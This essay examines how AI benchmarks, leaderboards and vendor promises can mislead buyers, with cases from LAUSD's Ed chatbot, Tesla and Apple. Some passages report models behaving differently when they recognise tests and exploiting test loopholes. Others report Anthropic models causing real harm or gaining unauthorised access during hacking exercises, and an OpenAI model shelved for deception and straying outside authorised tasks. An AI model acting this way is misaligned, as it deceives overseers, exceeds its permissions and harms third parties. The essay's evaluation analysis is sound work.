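Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos did not reach the company's next threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what score would have reached it. The complaint is fair because a developer that hasn't stated a cutoff can always decide that the latest improvement is too small to matter.

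### How settings change a score

Effort level controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. Most scores on Anthropic's page use each model's highest available effort, but the coding score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon uses medium effort. More effort doesn't always improve results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 originally stated that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max effort", but the company corrected this to "high effort" two days later.

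Extra computation takes time. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 percent of computer tasks at roughly 40 minutes each, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes each. A customer who needs each task done in ten minutes can't use either figure and would have to test at a setting that finishes within that time.

Tools can matter as much as effort. A model that can search the web or run calculations has a different task from one that can't. Fable scored 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, so a bank that blocks web access shouldn't expect the same score.

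Prompts are harder to standardise. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models with four scaffolds, meaning the instructions and software around a model. Coders rated 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. One scaffold included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. It raised one model's rating for giving this help to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. Using the same prompt for every model therefore keeps a test consistent but may favour one of them. If each developer tunes its own prompt, the results partly reflect how much effort it put into tuning.

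A model's benchmark score can depend on how many attempts it gets at each task. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model scored 72.7 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 80.2 percent when the system made several attempts at each task and used a scoring model to choose among them. A customer who pays for only one attempt per task should expect the lower figure.

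These differences can add up to a large gap between a developer's figure and an outsider's. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have achieved its higher score by using more computation, a better scaffold or a different set of problems. OpenAI had also tuned the released version of the model for speed and everyday use. Its original chart had included a lower result, close to Epoch's, for a run with less computation. Both figures may well have been accurate, but a customer who relied on the higher figure would have received a system that solved fewer than half as many problems as expected.

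### Meta's Llama 4 entry on a public leaderboard

Meta caused a similar dispute in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The company advertised a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That rating put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. The released version ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it.

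LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. Meta denied training its models on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of how companies used the site. They found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's launch. To show how much luck could help, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them.

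LMArena disputed parts of the study and replied that any developer was free to test several versions. New votes after a launch offset a lucky start, so luck alone probably can't keep a weak model near the top for long, but these votes don't correct for a developer choosing the version that best suits voters' tastes. Voters who like long, cheerful answers will keep favoring them, so the top-ranked model may be a poor choice for a company that wants short, accurate ones.

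### The Remote Labor Index

A test built from paid work avoids some of these problems, because someone has already judged the work worth buying. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

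An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score is the share of projects that pass. An agent gets no credit for a project that is nearly right, which suits a buyer who needs a finished product but can hide progress. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so its scores are weak evidence of how agents would do in jobs that mostly involve finding out what the client wants.

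In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects, or six of the 240. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026. If Anthropic used all 240 projects, that score represents 99 passes and has a confidence interval of 35 to 48 percent. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8 percent, were only one project apart, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other.

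Suppose a client pays $20 to have an agent attempt a job and $30 to have someone check the result, then hires a freelancer for $200 if the agent fails. Trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Compared with hiring the freelancer directly, the client would lose an average of $45 per project at a 2.5 percent success rate and save about $33 at 41.3 percent.

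Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated September 1. That model scored 17.9 percent, which would still have lost this client money, and its successor arrived ten weeks later. A client that began a careful three-month trial in September would have reached the right conclusion about Fable 5.1, but only after the model had been replaced.

At this pace, failed results go out of date faster than passes. A pass remains evidence about a model for as long as the customer can use that model. A finding that "AI can't do this" covers only the systems tested, and people tend to repeat it long after better ones are available. Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, so these can no longer show whether a later model is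 better. A buyer's best protection is a private test set of its own work that it can rerun whenever a vendor changes the model.

### The evaluation gap

Even a current score may not predict what a system will do in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evaluation gap and gives several reasons why testing before release has become harder. Abilities are uneven, so a model that answers expert science questions may fail to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic error in a long task. Models also exploit loopholes in tests and distinguish tests from real use more often than before. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

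A larger sample doesn't help with the last problem, unlike most others in this field. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, running more tests that it can recognise will only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic tries to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. It uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript of an automated behaviour test from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in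 which direction.

The size of the effect could vary a lot. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1 percent of transcripts, and the model behaves perfectly in the 43 percent where it recognises a test. The rate in the other transcripts is then 1 / 0.57, or about 1.8 percent. If those resemble real use, the audit understates the problem but not disastrously. The audit would be much more misleading if the model mainly recognised the most serious scenarios, since those would then be almost untested. Recognising a test can also make results look worse than they should if a model does something harmful because it takes the situation for a game.

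Results from one kind of test may not carry over to another. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping with misuse. UK AISI gave the same model a hacking exercise with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent, with a confidence interval of 11 to 35 percent).

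UK AISI ran a different test from Anthropic's, so its result doesn't show that Anthropic's figure was wrong. Ordinary customers don't run hacking exercises without safeguards. But few readers of the June announcement would have predicted a failure in one run out of five, so there is good reason to ask which situations an overall rating covers.

Testers can also get the test conditions wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts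 and found no other cases as serious. The incidents would not have happened if someone had checked the connection before the tests.

### Whether model tests can support claims about deployed systems

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that even good tests of a model can fail to predict its behaviour in deployment. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffold and C is the context, including the users and whoever supervises them. Testing M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference, and in practice they vary and affect B.

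Their example is two hospital tools built on one model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The tools behave differently, yet any test of the model alone would give them the same score.

Two coders also examined 16 benchmarks, most of them widely used, for qualities that matter when people work with a system. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it. That gap is serious for a hospital, where a doctor who can spot a wrong answer is the last safeguard. The audit didn't measure how well models perform, so it doesn't show that they are bad at helping users check answers.

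Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose judging generative AI by its effect on users. They define a system's utility as the change in what a person can do because of it. The baseline can be what the person could do before using the system, or what they could do now without it. The choice of baseline matters for a school because a tutor program may improve students' homework while leaving them no better, or even worse, at exams they take without it.

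Their evidence is more than two dozen cases in which systems with good scores disappointed in use. Like the failures Raji and colleagues collected, these cases show how benchmarks mislead but not how often. Measuring utility would also take months, need a comparison group and have to be repeated for each kind of user. Few organisations could keep up with new models arriving every ten weeks.

The best argument for benchmarks is that they are cheap to run, anyone with the tasks and settings can repeat them, and buyers can use them to compare many models on the same questions. Mondal and Bhardwaj say that benchmarks make standardised comparison possible, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests of models are useful for what they measure.

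Benchmarks work well for screening if the buyer treats a low score as stronger evidence than a high one. A model that fails a well-run test of reading invoices will probably also fail in the accounts department, where the scans are worse, and even a model that passes may fail there. A company choosing among 12 models could run them all on 200 of its own past tasks, drop the 10 worst and have its staff try the other two. It might occasionally discard a model that would have done well with a better prompt, but staff trials of all 12 would cost too much.

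### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer deciding whether to release a model faces the same gap between tests and use, with more at stake. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its "most aligned model" and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the October release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the new model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the new model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

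The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product, which many pass marks don't do. It also shows that a newer model can behave worse than the one before. It is weaker evidence that the models that pass are safe, because an outsider who knows only that a model fell below a standard can't tell how strict the standard is or how far the model missed it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, passed tests that its predecessor failed. The company may have fixed the underlying problem, or it may have adjusted the model until it passed those particular tests. OpenAI could rule out the second explanation by keeping some behaviour tests away from the people who train its models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

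### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has considered the right dangers. Some of the evidence comes from behaviour tests. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken that evidence.

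In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

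Their reason for judging the risk low matters as much as the judgment itself. If effective safeguards kept the risk low, a more capable model with the same safeguards might also be safe. If the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, the judgment becomes less reassuring with each stronger model, and Anthropic has released two stronger versions of Mythos since July.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text but removed nothing. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

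Anthropic has since given METR more access, letting a METR team work with access similar to an employee's and publish its conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive.

The first results concern a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage the consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, perhaps for good reasons, but readers need to see both versions to know whether a different result reflects more capable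 models or the new threshold.

According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed by the time it released Mythos 5.2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it could reasonably disagree.

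## Promises made before the system has been tested

METR and Anthropic disagree about evidence from models that already exist. A buyer who orders an unfinished system has only the vendor's account of what the system will do, so the buyer can lose a lot of money even if everyone involved is honest.

### How an early commitment becomes hard to reverse

The process often starts with a demonstration. Because the vendor chooses what to show, the audience learns that the system can succeed but not how often it does. A chatbot that answers 60 percent of people's questions well would answer ten randomly chosen questions well only about once in 165 attempts. But a vendor who has tried the questions beforehand can pick ten that the chatbot answers well.

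The buyer then commits money and announces a launch date, which gives its managers a reason to launch on time whatever the test results. The buyer may also stop looking at other products, move staff to other work and rebuild its procedures around the new system. Good evidence of how well the system works comes only when people start using it, and by then it is expensive to stop.

To take invented figures, suppose a city orders a $6 million chatbot to replace its telephone helpline. The city would not have ordered it had it known that the chatbot would be worth only $2.5 million more than the helpline. But it learns this only after paying $3 million and closing the helpline, which would cost $1 million to reopen. Finishing the project means paying another $3 million for something worth $2.5 million, a further loss of $0.5 million. Stopping means a further loss of $1 million, so the city should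 finish the project.

People also persist with failing projects because they hate to write off what they have already spent. The city could end up with a bad chatbot even without making that mistake.

### The Los Angeles schools' chatbot

In February 2023, the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the US, invited bids for an AI assistant for its students and their parents. It chose AllHere, a Boston startup best known for sending families automated texts about absences. Peele, Márquez Rosales and Festerwald (2026), in *FBI Raid of L.A. Supe Carvalho’s Home, Office*, describe a $6.2 million contract with an initial two-year term from July 2023 and three one-year options. The district told reporters that nothing like the assistant existed off the shelf, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails*.

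Superintendent Alberto Carvalho launched the chatbot, a cartoon sun called Ed, on March 20, 2024. *Los Angeles Unified Bets Big on 'Ed,' an AI Tool for Students* (Langreo, 2024) reported that about 1,000 students had been trying it since January. Carvalho said 55,000 students would now have access, and that all students might get it in "just a matter of weeks", once the district had reached "a level of confidence" in it. This condition was not an acceptance criterion, because it didn't specify what result would give the district confidence.

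On June 14, AllHere sent most of its staff home without pay, and the district switched off the chatbot, Ed. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) reports that the district had paid $3 million by then. Parents and students could still use the online portal behind Ed, which combined grades, assignments and other records. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September.

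The table compares promises by Carvalho and the district with later accounts, mainly from the Los Angeles Times and Keierleber and Moore (2026), *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*.

| Promise | Later accounts |
|---|---|
| Accurate, helpful and private answers to any question | Ed answered only questions it recognised, and might otherwise reply "Ask your teacher" |
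| Immediate access for 55,000 students at 101 schools | A small number of schools tried it, each with a sample of students and parents |
| Access for every student within weeks, or by the autumn | The district switched the chatbot off after 12 weeks |
| An individual learning plan for every student | The full rollout was on hold in November 2024 |
| Student data would stay within the district's system | A former AllHere engineer alleged that most requests went to servers abroad |

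### What is known about Ed and its testing

The chatbot did work to some extent. At the launch, students typed in questions and got "rather boilerplate but potentially helpful answers", according to the Los Angeles Times. The district withdrew Ed because, it said, AllHere's staff could no longer supervise the chatbot's conversations, not because the chatbot had failed a test.

After the collapse, experts advised other districts to try new tools on a small group first. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) quotes one such recommendation. Los Angeles had nominally done this, but it did not run the pilot until six months after the contract began, and it planned to give 55 times as many students access about two months after that. Langreo's account of the launch gives the pilot's size and starting month but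 no results.

Education Week (2024) compares Ed with Jill Watson, a chatbot that helps adult learners at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Its developers began work in 2016 and were still testing it eight years later, in 60 or 70 of about 3,000 classes. Few school districts could wait that long, but the comparison suggests that Los Angeles had allowed too little time to fix any problems that came up in its pilot.

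The most serious claims about the product come from Chris Whiteley, a senior engineer whom AllHere laid off in April 2024. In *Whistleblower*, Keierleber (2024) reports that Whiteley warned the district that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, the text sent to the language model, even when the question had nothing to do with it. A user who typed "Hello" got back the student's grades and progress towards graduation. Whiteley also said that seven in eight requests went to servers outside the US. He told Keierleber that "the product worked, right, but it worked by cheating".

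Whiteley showed reporters some of the source code, which makes the account more credible, but no official finding is public yet. The district's inspector general opened an inquiry, as Keierleber reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*. The office's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 don't mention AllHere. Carvalho also promised a task force of outside experts, which had published nothing by March 2026.

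The district could have checked these claims with little effort before the launch. A tester could have created accounts for invented students, typed a few greetings and questions, and read the logs to see what information the chatbot sent and where.

Ed's main purpose was to improve learning and attendance, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did. Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, a professor at the University of Southern California, said there was no evidence the tool could do what the district said it could, according to the article on LAist's site. Twelve weeks with a few schools would have been too short to find out.

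A technical review could have raised doubts before the pilot. Ed needed information from dozens of school systems, and AllHere had no track record of connecting such systems. *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024) quotes the consultant Michael Feldstein's guess that the job could cost ten times what AllHere was being paid. Another analyst noticed that the contract didn't mention some of the data the chatbot would need. Both spoke after the collapse, when it was easier to be sceptical, though Feldstein said he had thought the project too ambitious from the start.

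One district official later defended the choice of AllHere by pointing to favourable press coverage of the company and its founder. Such coverage is poor evidence about a product that the company has not yet built. The district also had a small financial interest in Ed's success, because AllHere had agreed to pay it 2 percent of sales to other school districts. Those sales would have had to reach $150 million for the district to recover the $3 million it paid.

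### The allegations about money

The criminal case concerns AllHere's finances, not the quality of its chatbot. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she told investors the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020 when it had earned about $11,000 (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). They also say she listed customers it didn't have, including New York City's schools.

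Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty. According to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*, she was in talks with prosecutors in April 2025 to resolve the case. Keierleber and Moore found that the court last postponed a hearing in September 2025 and that, as of March 2026, the file showed no activity since then.

On February 25, 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office. It also searched the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a consultant who had helped sell AllHere's technology to the district and says the company owes her $630,000. Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe* reports that sources told the Los Angeles Times the searches were connected to the chatbot contract. The FBI has not described the investigation. The school board put Carvalho on paid leave two days after the searches.

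Carvalho denies any wrongdoing and says he had no role in choosing AllHere. He resigned on June 21. Blume (2026) reported in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* that Carvalho was still under investigation, with no announced timeline, and that prosecutors had not charged him or Kerr.

The district says it suffered no financial harm and received specific services and products for its $3 million. Keierleber and Moore found this hard to confirm, partly because the district took 17 months to respond to requests for the records.

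In September 2026, the district began blocking all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets, as LAist reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) attributes the block to a new policy on screen time, so it was not a judgment of Ed.

A buyer has to check a vendor's finances as well as its product, because a chatbot that passes every test can still stop working if the vendor runs out of money. AllHere's chatbot was working in Miami-Dade, Carvalho's former district, and had more than 3,000 users when the company ran out of money. Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy* reports that the district lost its way of contacting those users, threw away its marketing materials and had to remove the chat option from its app.

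### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a district is considering a $6 million contract for a system that will be worth $10 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. (These figures are also invented.) It gains $4 million if the system works and loses $6 million if it fails. At even odds, signing at once loses $1 million on average:

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1

Now suppose that a reliable pilot costs $0.3 million, and that the district signs only if the system passes. It still gains $4 million half of the time, but the other half it loses only the cost of the pilot. The average gain is $1.7 million:

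0.5 × 4 − 0.3 = 1.7

The pilot has improved the average result by $2.7 million, nine times what it cost. The table shows how this changes with the odds.

| Chance that the system works | Average result of signing at once | Average result of a pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −$5.5 million | −$0.1 million |
| 50 percent | −$1.0 million | +$1.7 million |
| 80 percent | +$2.0 million | +$2.9 million |
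| 95 percent | +$3.5 million | +$3.5 million |
| 98 percent | +$3.8 million | +$3.6 million |

If the chance of success is 98 percent, the pilot is not worth its price, because it has only a 2 percent chance of saving the district $6 million. If the chance of success is 5 percent, the district should keep its money. The pilot is the best choice when the chance is between 7.5 and 95 percent, which probably covers most new AI products.

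Real pilots make mistakes. If this pilot passed 20 percent of the systems that don't work and rejected 10 percent of those that do, the average gain at even odds would fall from $1.7 million to $0.9 million, which is still much better than signing at once.

The pilot could also delay a system that works. If a six-month delay cost the district $1 million in benefits, signing immediately would be better whenever the chance of success was above about 81 percent. This is the best argument against testing a product that already has a good record elsewhere. But vendors with deadlines tend to assume their product has such a record, and the buyer needs some evidence that it does.

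The order of the steps also matters. Los Angeles signed first and piloted later, so the pilot could save only money that the district had not yet paid. If the district in the example could cancel the contract after paying half, signing at once would gain an average of $0.5 million at even odds instead of losing $1 million, but that is still $1.2 million less than it would gain by running the pilot first.

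A pilot also can't show whether the vendor will survive. Jeremy Roschelle of the education nonprofit Digital Promise told Education Week in 2024 that he expected only about a third of new startups selling AI products to schools to be around a year later. Suppose a system passes its pilot and works, but the vendor has a one-in-three chance of lasting long enough to deliver the benefits. If the district pays the full $6 million in advance, it loses about $2.7 million on average.

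Smaller trials reduce both risks. Rob Nelson of the University of Pennsylvania suggested to Young that schools put $10,000 into each of five teacher-led projects and listen to the teachers. The $50,000 total would be less than 1 percent of the cost of the Los Angeles contract. The projects could show which parts of an assistant teachers would use, though not whether one assistant can draw on every school database.

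### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla sold self-driving software to thousands of individual drivers, who could not run a trial before buying. In October 2016, it announced that all its new cars had the hardware to drive themselves, and it began charging for the software, which it promised to deliver later. A promotional video showed a car driving itself and said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

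Tesla's video showed chosen cases. In testimony reported by Reuters in 2023, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, said the car followed a route mapped in advance. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could already use, but a viewer could not have known that.

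In 2016, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019, he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla missed both dates. In January 2025, Musk said the company would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had bought the software, which appears to conflict with the 2016 claim about hardware.

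Tesla has since started a small driverless taxi service, whose crash record is too unclear to compare with that of human drivers. Owners still have to supervise their own cars. The fully autonomous driving Musk had predicted had still not arrived at the end of October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners’ Lawsuit Seeking ‘Full Self-Driving’ Refunds* (2026).

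In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) cites marketing from May 2021 onwards, including a statement that the system "is designed to be able to" make trips with no action from the driver. That wording describes an aim, but a customer could easily think it describes what the car on sale can already do.

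The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid losing its sales licence for that period. Tesla had already renamed the software "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By February 17, 2026, it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it kept both licences, as the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The ruling settled what Tesla could call its products in California but did not give any driver a refund.

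On October 16, 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of California buyers sue Tesla together to get their money back. The buyers say that Tesla misrepresented what its cars' hardware could do. The judges found that the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the hardware claim before buying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case is still pending. But the decision may matter a great deal, because few people will pay a lawyer to recover a few thousand dollars on their own.

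On October 29, a court in Seoul rejected a claim for refunds by 88 Tesla owners, who had complained that Tesla Korea began selling an automated driving option around March 2017 and still had not delivered it more than eight years later. The court found that the contract had not promised driving without human intervention, that Tesla had delivered some of the functions, and that the rest depended on technical progress and regulators' approval. It also found that buyers had known some functions could take a long time.

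The California and Seoul decisions are compatible because they answer different questions. The DMV asked what an advertisement would lead people to believe, while the Seoul court asked what Tesla had agreed to do. An advertisement can mislead people even when the contract promises very little. A buyer paying for a future ability should therefore check that the contract includes it, with a date and a test.

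### Apple's delayed Siri features

In June 2024, Apple announced a version of its voice assistant Siri that would use personal information on a customer's phone, such as messages and calendar entries, to answer questions and act in other apps. It advertised these features when it launched the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025, Apple said the features would take longer than expected and withdrew an advertisement that showed them.

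Bloomberg reported at the time that the features had worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time in Apple's own tests. That is enough for an impressive demonstration but not for daily use. At an 80 percent success rate, someone who made five requests a day would get five good results on only a third of days. At two-thirds, that would fall to 13 percent of days.

Apple's testing stopped the company from releasing features that often failed, but by then people had been buying the phones for six months. Some of them sued Apple in federal court in California that March, arguing that the advertisements had persuaded them to pay for features that did not exist.

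### When an early promise is reasonable

A serious argument for promising early is that developers need money to build a new system before anyone can test it, and investors and first customers are more likely to pay for an ambitious goal than a modest one. Some ambitious goals are met, even if late. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

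AI is also improving so quickly that a false claim may soon become true. A vendor who said in October 2025 that an AI agent could complete two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index would have been wrong by a wide margin, but right thirteen months later.

Progress at other companies doesn't necessarily help the people who bought the original product. Government Technology reports that better-funded companies were quickly overtaking AllHere's technology while AllHere was collapsing. Ed's main technical problem was getting data safely out of dozens of school systems, and better language models would not have solved it.

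Fast progress is a reason for buyers to commit later, so a vendor's claim that AI is advancing rapidly is also a reason not to sign a five-year contract. Suppose the $10 million system in the earlier example delivers its benefits evenly over five years. If the district waits a year, it loses $2 million of those benefits. But if the price halves in that year and the chance of success rises from 50 to 90 percent, waiting gains $4.2 million on average, compared with $1.7 million for a pilot now. Prices and reliability may improve more slowly than this.

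The case for early promises also depends on who loses if they fail. Brin's forecast came true three years late, but the public had not paid in advance for rides, so the cost fell mainly on Google's shareholders, who could spread their risks and sell their shares. Tesla's customers had paid in advance for the software, and many may have sold their cars before it could do what they expected. A driver who pays $8,000 for a feature due in one year, receives it after six and keeps the car for eight gets two years of use instead of the seven they paid for.

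People who never chose to take part may also bear some of the loss. Drivers who believe a car can drive itself may stop watching the road, which endangers everyone else on it. Students in Los Angeles did not negotiate the contract with AllHere, and if Whiteley is right, nobody can undo the exposure of their records.

An early promise is easiest to defend when the vendor presents it as a target, says what it has tested so far, and takes money only from people who understand the risk or can get their money back. The buyer should also keep its existing service running until the new one has passed a test. These conditions would make some projects harder to fund, and a few good ones might never start. But a vendor who is confident in its product can afford to offer a refund. On a $6 million contract, a full refund would cost the vendor an average of $120,000 if the system has a 98 percent chance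 of working, and $3 million if it has a 50 percent chance. Refusing to offer a refund may therefore be a sign that the system is less likely to work, although a small company may just lack the cash.

A refund is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt, so the buyer is safer holding money back until the system passes its tests. When AllHere collapsed, Miami-Dade had already paid about $1.6 million and could withhold only a final payment of about $200,000.

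## Independent checks, purchase contracts and legal duties

A buyer that withholds payment until a system passes its tests must also decide who runs them. The vendor knows the product best and can usually test it most cheaply, but the buyer has good reasons to be skeptical of the result.

### Why a developer's own test persuades others less

Suppose a test passes 90 percent of the systems that work and 20 percent of those that don't, and a buyer thinks a system has an even chance of working. A pass should raise the buyer's estimate to 82 percent. Now suppose the vendor could have run four such tests on different data and published only a pass. A system that doesn't work would pass at least one of them 59 percent of the time, so the published pass should raise the estimate to only 63 percent. The vendor knows how many tests it ran and the buyer doesn't, so they can reasonably draw different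 conclusions from the same result.

Developers can overstate a system's performance without being dishonest. They tend to test on data they already have, which often resemble the training data. They are also more likely to look for mistakes in a disappointing result than in a pleasing one. An inflated figure may also have few consequences for them, because customers who can't measure the error rate may never find out.

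An outside tester has less reason than the developer to favour the product, but needs the exact version and settings that customers will get. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on a public leaderboard, for example, differed from the one it released. If the system gives stable outputs, the tester can later check that the versions match by rerunning a few hundred of the test cases on the delivered product.

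The tester also needs data that the developer has not seen. If the developer insists on running the system, the tester can send the inputs without the answers and score the outputs. The developer will then have seen those inputs, so the next test needs new ones.

Evolv removed failures from a private test report, which shows why the tester must be free to publish. An agreement signed before the test can let the developer correct factual errors and withhold details that would help attackers, while barring it from removing results.

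A financial conflict of interest can compromise even a tester with full access. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reports that the US government relies on "independent" assessors to check cloud companies' security claims, and that those companies pay the assessors. An assessor that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient rival. Assessors would have less incentive to be lenient if buyers paid for the test jointly.

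### A trial of third-party assurance

A test measures what a system does. Assurance, a term from accounting, also covers how an organisation built the system and decided to use it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, January 2026) presents an assurance method designed for outside assessors.

The assessor interviews people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of affected communities. The questions cover every stage from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then grades the process and the outcome of each stage separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A team that carefully studied how staff do a task today but built a system that does it worse would get a good grade for process and a bad one for outcome.

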